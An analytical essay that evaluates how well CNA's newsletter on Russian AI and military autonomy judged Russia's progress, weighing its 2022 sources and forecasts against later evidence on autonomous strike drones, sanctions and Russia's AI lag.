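The organisers of Dronnitsa publicised it on Telegram, which CNA had begun to treat as a serious source. CNA explained in Issue 42 that Russian-language channels, many with millions of subscribers, had quickly become the place to look for news of the war, and that defence experts had moved their discussions there.

The newsletter gave the example of Viktor Murakhovsky, the chief editor of a military magazine, who discussed the future of the tank on his channel in June. He argued that a tank can destroy anything its crew can see, but the crew often doesn't notice a threat in time. He therefore wanted each tank to carry tiny drones, as expendable as shells, to look over hills and around corners up to four or five kilometres away. He also expected remotely controlled tanks to advance ahead of crewed ones. CNA connected his ideas to the heavy losses of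 tanks in Ukraine and added that volunteers had tested a Mavic drone from a tank a few weeks after his post.

Telegram gave the newsletter faster access to an argument inside the Russian military community. Murakhovsky writes under his own name and has a reputation to lose, so his post is good evidence of what a well-informed Russian thought about tanks, but it is not evidence that the army agreed.

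Combat reports were harder to assess in any medium. An Orlan-10 operator said in one newspaper account that he had tracked a Ukrainian unit for several hours before artillery destroyed it. The defence ministry claimed in a video that rockets struck within five minutes of a drone sending coordinates. TASS reported that Russian forces had killed 37 Ukrainian drone operators in two days. CNA could not check any of these claims. They all came from the Russian side, which wanted to look effective, and such accounts seldom mention strikes that missed.

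CNA usually warned readers that Russian claims might be unreliable. It labelled one video of an Orion drone strike "validity unverified", wrote that artillery had "supposedly" destroyed the unit in the Orlan-10 story, and explained that the ministry released footage to maintain support for the war. It was less careful with the 37 operators, writing that TASS "noted" the killings, as though they were established. Statements that embarrass the people who make them are more trustworthy. For example, pro-Russian volunteers admitted to an acute shortage of drone pilots because Ukraine keeps finding and targeting them, and they had little reason to exaggerate this, except perhaps to attract recruits.

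### The drone that would recognise NATO equipment

The RIA Novosti story in Issue 37 came closest to a report of AI at the front. It described a proposed catalogue of visible-light and infrared images, which a neural network would compare with images from a drone. According to the agency's source, the network could recognise a vehicle in many different conditions, even if the vehicle was only briefly or partly visible. The drone itself could then map enemy positions and share the map with command posts. In a reconnaissance-strike contour, the operator would no longer have to search the video for targets.

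CNA's account lacks technical details. It also gives no error rate, test result or delivery date, and without these nobody can tell whether the system was a working prototype or an idea. Accounts also differ on how certain the plan was. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* quotes a machine translation in which drones "will receive" the catalogue, while CNA wrote only that the Russian military was considering it.

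CNA doubted that Russia could soon build such a system, but did not find the idea far-fetched. CSIS saw little reason to believe that Russia was already using AI-enabled autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It was more worried about the future, and quoted the same story to support its view that Russia probably had the means to deploy autonomous weapons, with or without advanced AI. The story was thin, and CNA's doubt seems the better reading of it. The system would also have faced a practical difficulty, because in the spring of 2022 much of Ukraine's armour was of Soviet design, like Russia's. A catalogue of NATO vehicles would have missed many Ukrainian tanks, and adding Soviet models to it might have marked Russian tanks as targets.

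### Three articles from *Military Thought*

On 8 September CNA published a special issue with translations of three articles from *Voennaya Mysl* (*Military Thought*), a leading Russian military journal. The newsletter had summarised such articles before. The full translations let readers who did not know Russian follow the reasoning themselves.

In the first article, two generals and a reserve colonel predict that small, mobile groups will fight future wars without a continuous front line, and that AI-based systems will help commanders make accurate decisions quickly. They also report a consensus among military experts that large wars are unlikely before 2030. CNA considered the article typical of current Russian military writing and stated that all three pieces dated from after the invasion. But this one never discusses the war in Ukraine, and its latest example is the unrest in Kazakhstan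 in January 2022, so the three officers may have drafted it before the invasion.

The second article is far more practical. Lieutenant General Yeryomin and Colonel Chorny concede that Russia's existing measures against drones are ineffective. Radars often miss small, slow, low-flying aircraft, the fuses of anti-aircraft missiles may fail to go off near them, and the larger missiles cost too much to use on them. This admission by serving officers is better evidence of Russia's difficulties than official videos are of its successes. The two officers propose that all troops, not only air defence units, report drones using a single coordinate system, and that small radars with overlapping fields cover the most likely approaches. In one of their schemes, a mixed unit first tries to jam a drone and shoots at it only if jamming fails.

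In the third, Colonel of Justice Glukhov argues that military AI has developed faster than the law. He finds no rule in Russian or international law that requires a person to approve a machine's lethal decision. He wants legislators to list the decisions that only people may take and the weapons that may never have AI, and to specify when a machine must stop, for example when an enemy surrenders. He considers systems that learn the hardest case, because the developer cannot answer for a program that has since changed itself and the operator cannot fully control behaviour he does not know.

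Glukhov writes that the government plans to spend 244 billion roubles on AI by 2024. This figure needs checking because it is several times the budget of the AI federal project. He may have counted a wider range of spending or repeated an old proposal. CNA did not comment on the figure.

### "A Year's Reflection"

A week later the team published *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia: A Year's Reflection*, a paper of about five pages on what had changed since its long report of May 2021. The analysts did not cite sources for most of their points and said they had not intended to. The paper is best read as the opinion of people who had followed the subject for more than two years.

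They judged that reconnaissance drones had made Russian artillery strikes somewhat effective, but that many of the drones had been lost. Russia lacked long-range combat drones and might be turning to Iran for them. It had used mine-clearing robots only piecemeal and had no combat robots on the ground or autonomous vessels at sea. The defence ministry was nevertheless continuing to pursue military AI, and in August it had announced a department to put AI into weapons.

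Despite pre-war interest in AI for commanders, the analysts wrote that open sources had "not identified the use of AI" or machine learning in Russian military activity in Ukraine. They added that AI is hard to detect because it lacks the usual visual signs. A photograph can show a crashed drone, but seldom whether software or a person chose its target. The finding covers only public evidence up to September 2022, and does not establish that Russia used no AI or rule out simpler kinds of autonomy. CNA had reported in Issue 42 that some Zala reconnaissance drones could apparently fly without a radio link, which an aircraft can do by following a preset route.

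On governance, the team expected Russia to struggle even to replace government computers without Western hardware and software, let alone to introduce AI, but it credited officials with some progress on test zones for new technology, anonymised data for companies and a code of ethics. The team was gloomier about human capital. Tax breaks and cheap mortgages had not stopped the emigration, and officials were considering a Soviet practice that required graduates of state-funded courses to work at assigned organisations for three years.

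Coverage of the private sector was the most balanced. Companies had dealt with import substitution since 2014, so sanctions forced them to pursue existing goals faster. Demand for Russian replacements was strong, but the analysts expected the sector to shrink and depend more on the state and large corporations. They could not say whether the start-ups would survive.

According to the paper, most of Russia's foreign partnerships had ended within six months, and Samsung was among the partners that had withdrawn. But eight days earlier, in Issue 45, CNA had reported that Samsung was teaching at 26 Russian universities, four more than the previous autumn. Samsung may have ended some activities and kept others, but the paper does not explain the difference.

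The team concluded that the outlook for Russian progress in AI and autonomy was "bleak". In 2021 it had already thought a breakthrough unlikely, and it now expected any attempt to match the United States or China to take much longer. It based this prediction largely on the loss of people and imported technology. It said Russia might find ways around both losses and urged readers to keep watching.

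### Where the series stops

Issue 45, of 7 September 2022, is the latest known numbered issue. The special issue followed a day later, and neither contains a farewell. The special issue has a new Navy contract number, N00014-22-D-7001, but the reflection published a week later has the old one. Neither the special issue nor the reflection explains the new contract, and the change of number does not show why the series stopped.

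CNA's *Newsletters* page still listed *AI and Autonomy in Russia* as biweekly in May 2026, with no closing date or reason. The entry is probably out of date, because its description calls the newsletter *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, a name CNA dropped in 2021.

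## Who used the newsletter, and how its judgments have held up

The newsletter's best-documented readers are US defence institutions, which copied, listed or summarised individual issues. Scholars instead cited the long 2021 report, and Bendett reached the general public mostly under his own name.

### Copies and summaries of single issues

A week after Issue 23 came out, the Naval Postgraduate School, which trains American officers, summarised it on a blog called The Scuttlebutt. *AI and Autonomy in Russia Update* (Mortimore, 2021) lists nine highlights, none with a caveat. One is "AI use by the Orbital Space Station", although the station was only planned and CNA had noted that its AI was unexplained. Another is a training pipeline for commanders of "autonomous systems units", whereas the issue described a trial course for officers of drone units. CNA's own page of highlights may already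 have shortened these items. Even so, an officer who read only the blog would have formed a higher opinion of Russian AI than CNA held.

The Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), a Defense Department service for researchers, listed the same issue with only CNA's abstract, which mentions that the issue relies on Russian-language open sources. The information centre that Bendett advises is probably DSIAC, so the listing may not reflect independent interest. The Pentagon's technical archive also holds at least one issue, Issue 11, cleared for unlimited public release. The archive routinely takes in research the Pentagon pays for, so a copy there is evidence that people could find the newsletter, but not that they read it.

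No known press article or scholarly reference list cites a numbered issue, but nobody has published a systematic count of citations, and journalists often use background reading without naming it.

### The long report in scholarship

Scholars had good reasons to prefer the long report, which has named authors and covers the whole field. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze 2022), a study for a Philadelphia think tank, cites the long report once among more than a hundred notes, along with a paper by Fink on future warfare, a Chatham House study that Bendett co-wrote, and one of Marks's interviews with Bendett. Nadibaidze knew the CNA team's work well but did not cite the newsletter. Academic writing on Russia's policy towards autonomous weapons has used the long report in the same way.

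Nadibaidze cites only one page of the report, for the point that trials of unmanned systems, especially in Syria, had encouraged Russia to pursue autonomy. She does not repeat CNA's warnings about its sources beside the citation, but she gives a similar warning that it is difficult to assess capabilities from media reports and manufacturers' information.

Nadibaidze's study also helps to check a figure in the newsletter. She gives 5.26 billion roubles as the government's planned investment in AI until 2024, the same sum that CNA gave in Issue 37 as the original allocation for the AI federal project. If she is right, the sum covered more than one year, and the "massive increase" to 17 billion was more likely real.

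The defence libraries circulated the report too. DSIAC posted a notice about it in May 2021, and the Naval Postgraduate School's page for Bendett's briefing reprints the executive summary. Both retain the conclusion that Russia had serious weaknesses in education and training. Neither mentions that many Russians who talk about AI do not understand it, or that the report is not a technical review. Edmonds and colleagues had put both cautions in the methodology section, so anyone who copied only the summary left them out.

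### Bendett in the press and at CNAS

Defense One, an American news site, lists twenty articles that Bendett wrote or co-wrote and describes him as a researcher at CNA. At least four concern the drafting of Russia's 2019 AI strategy, so he was already a public authority on the subject before the newsletter existed. Two date from the war and closely match the newsletter's views. One asks where Russia's drones are, as CNA did in Issue 33, and the other suggests that Russia's AI boom may not survive sanctions and emigration. The listed titles and summaries do not mention the newsletter.

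Bendett's next substantial papers appeared under the name of CNAS, where he is an adjunct fellow. In CNAS's *Russian Military Debates AI Development and Use* (2023), he wrote that the defence ministry saw AI as a tool for making decisions and managing drones, with a human in the loop. He thought sanctions could "certainly" thwart Putin's ambition to lead in AI. In the original version, published by Azure Forum under the same title, he also wrote that Russia's leaders believed they were in a technological competition for survival.

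The press did not always preserve Bendett's meaning. *Putin's hope for AI to increase information control*, a news story probably from August 2023, credits CNAS with arguing that Russia's place in the world "depends on AI research and development results", but in the paper Bendett was describing what Putin says in speeches. The passage also omits Bendett's remark about sanctions.

Bendett also wrote the 2024 CNAS report that found it difficult to tell whether Russia had used AI-enabled weapons, so the report does not independently confirm the doubts he had helped to form in the newsletter. By then he was less pessimistic about Russia's prospects. Twenty months earlier, the CNA team had called the outlook for Russian AI and autonomy "bleak". CNAS (2024) describes sanctions as constraining Russian AI "to a certain extent" and says the military was adding AI to aerial drones, some ground robots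 and loitering munitions (drones that search for a target and explode on it). In its press release, CNAS (2024) said Russia intended to remain a "formidable player".

### Drones that recognise targets

CNA's doubts in 2022 about automatic target recognition remained reasonable for some time. In Fox News' *Strike Destroys Russian Missile Complex in Crimea*, from about August 2023, the consultant Rebekah Koffler said that Russia had so far failed to put AI-enabled targeting into practice.

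Russia then made progress with much simpler equipment than the proposed catalogue of NATO vehicles. Bondar's CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes the Molniya, a cheap strike drone that volunteers first built in garages and that reached the front by May 2024. An operator finds a target on the video feed and locks onto it. The onboard computer then tracks that patch of the image by its contrast and movement and corrects the drone's course, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software does not identify the object it is tracking, and a person still chooses the target, so the Molniya in this form does not contradict CNA's doubts about recognition.

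The V2U, a drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms, is a more serious challenge to CNA's view. According to Bondar, it searches for targets with a trained neural network and attacks without an operator. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar treats this as a sign that the drones chose their own targets. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could have been involved in May. The ones from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, which makes them much better evidence of autonomy.

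Bondar's account of the software is less clear. She writes that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network, but also that it identifies things by contrast, shape and motion instead of classifying them. These statements do not fit together well, because YOLOv5 normally assigns a category to each object it finds. She also suggests that the drones coordinate by looking at markings on one another's wings, but says this is an inference.

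Manufacturers' claims still need as much caution as they did in 2022. Zala said its Lancet loitering munition had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's work than software's.

In 2022, CNA correctly identified the need for a large collection of images as the main technical obstacle. The war has helped Russia overcome it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that in 2025 the military began systematically collecting drone video, flight data and strike results, partly to train AI models. The Russian military now rates its AI for images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-step scale of technological readiness. This is a self-assessment, so it may be generous.

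### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe no human chose the final target. In their account, an operator programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station. The drone could stay on course using stored images of the terrain. As it approached, it picked out an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and attacked it.

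The investigators reached this conclusion partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six emitted no radio signals. Each drone they examined also contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so specialists could look at its terrain images and code, which they said showed the kinds of targets it was trained to attack.

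The absence of an antenna is good evidence that nobody steered the drone at the end of its flight, but it doesn't show that the drone chose a target, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates has no operator at the end either. The claim that the drone chose its target depends on the code, and the public has only the investigators' description of it. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising American chips in Russian weapons. The investigators' account is still quite strong, because it agrees with the earlier V2U wreckage and with similar finds from before the attack.

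Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. This is uncertain because Bondar had already referred in April to civilian casualties from the V2U.

CNA's doubts about target recognition held up well for roughly three years but are now out of date. The open sources available in 2022 probably could not have supported a different forecast. In January of that year, Nadibaidze also found that the unmanned vehicles Russia was using were still remotely operated. It is still impossible to tell whether Russia secretly used some AI in Ukraine in 2022. The best evidence about later drones came from specialists who took them apart, and CNA would have been unlikely to find it in the Russian press reports on which it based the newsletter.

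Statements about doctrine were a poor guide to what happened. Bendett reported in 2023 and 2024 that the Russian military favoured keeping humans in the loop, and CSIS finds that this is still the approach in command systems. But jamming gave drone makers a strong reason to remove the radio link through which a human controls the drone.

### Sanctions and foreign technology

CNA made two predictions about sanctions, and only one was right. Russia did remain dependent on foreign technology, as CNA expected. Bondar examined data on 705 components relevant to AI from Russian unmanned systems. American companies accounted for about 69 percent of the memory hardware, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors, while China supplied less than 9 percent of all the components. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but Ruberry notes that buyers can get it through resale markets.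 Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes smuggled Intel and Nvidia chips as the best hardware for Russia's "sovereign" AI.

The dependence extends to software. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt foreign AI models, including Mistral from France, Qwen from China and Llama from the United States, for military use. They can download these models and run them on closed networks, so sanctions on hardware do little to prevent this.

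In *A Year's Reflection*, CNA also predicted that sanctions would probably continue to make it hard for Russia to acquire useful combat drones. This has not held up. Sanctions made sophisticated aircraft harder to build, but the army found that it could do a great deal with crude ones such as the Molniya, which has a foam and plywood airframe and commercial electronics. Its early version reportedly cost around $300. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the larger Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which cost around $50,000 each.

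Some evidence for a different forecast was available in 2022, much of it in the newsletter. CNA had reported on thousands of Chinese commercial drones at the front, on the legalisation of parallel imports, and on the volunteers behind Dronnitsa. Another volunteer group, Project Archangel, began training drone pilots that year and later spread to about 20 Russian cities. The defence ministry copied such groups when it founded Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre, in August 2024. The evidence from 2022 suggested that Russia might get useful drones without its established arms makers, though nobody could have predicted the Molniya from it.

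CNA was too generous to Kronstadt, one of those arms makers, when it did not challenge the company's claim to use only domestic components. Ukrainian specialists later found many commercial American parts in the company's Orion drones. By August 2025, according to Bondar, industry observers thought Kronstadt was heading for bankruptcy.

### Russia's lag in general AI

CNA's judgment that Russia would not catch up with the United States or China has held up best. Bondar concludes that Russia is not competing in frontier AI and builds applications on other countries' models. Russia's revised AI strategy of February 2024 sets a target of 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) of computing capacity by 2030, up from 0.073. Russia.Post's *Frontline AI* goes further, saying that Russia is "not even participating" in the race to build civilian AI. That is an exaggeration, since Yandex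 released its own large language model in 2022. Open sources at the time of CNA's judgment already pointed clearly to a lag.

But CNA applied the word "bleak" to AI and autonomy together, and the two have developed very differently. Russia.Post argues that Russia is competitive in military AI because military AI needs less computing power. This seems right for drones. Training a leading language model requires a huge data centre, whereas the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs less than many phones.

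The long 2021 report was more accurate on this point than the pessimistic 2022 paper. In the report, Edmonds and colleagues warned that Russia might turn other countries' inventions into weapons. Russia's weakness in chips and mass production made that seem less likely for drones, but its engineers can now buy chips through resellers and assemble drones from simple materials.

AI for commanders has advanced much less. CNA found no public evidence of it in Ukraine in 2022. According to CSIS, an earlier digital command system for front-line units failed because of unreliable data links, poor integration and weak resistance to jamming. In August 2025 the defence ministry announced a replacement, Svod, which was due to begin trials with units that autumn. The Russian military rates its AI for processing text at only 1 to 3 on the readiness scale. Officials have little reason to understate their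 progress, so the low rating is credible. CNA's caution about command systems still looks justified.

It is too early to judge the prediction that emigration would hold Russia back. The government's target is for 15,500 AI specialists to graduate each year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, but graduates who leave the country still count towards it.

Nadibaidze returned to the subject in a podcast interview in November 2026. According to the episode's introduction, Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), she explains why talk of "killer robots" misses what matters about the Zaporizhzhia strike. She also discusses how Russian developers obtain Western chips and chatbots despite sanctions, and how to read Russian military journals without exaggerating what the army can do. Overall, she thinks Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat for that. CNA had similarly written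 in September 2022 that Russia's difficulties contrasted sharply with Ukraine's ability to field combat drones. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is now testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea.
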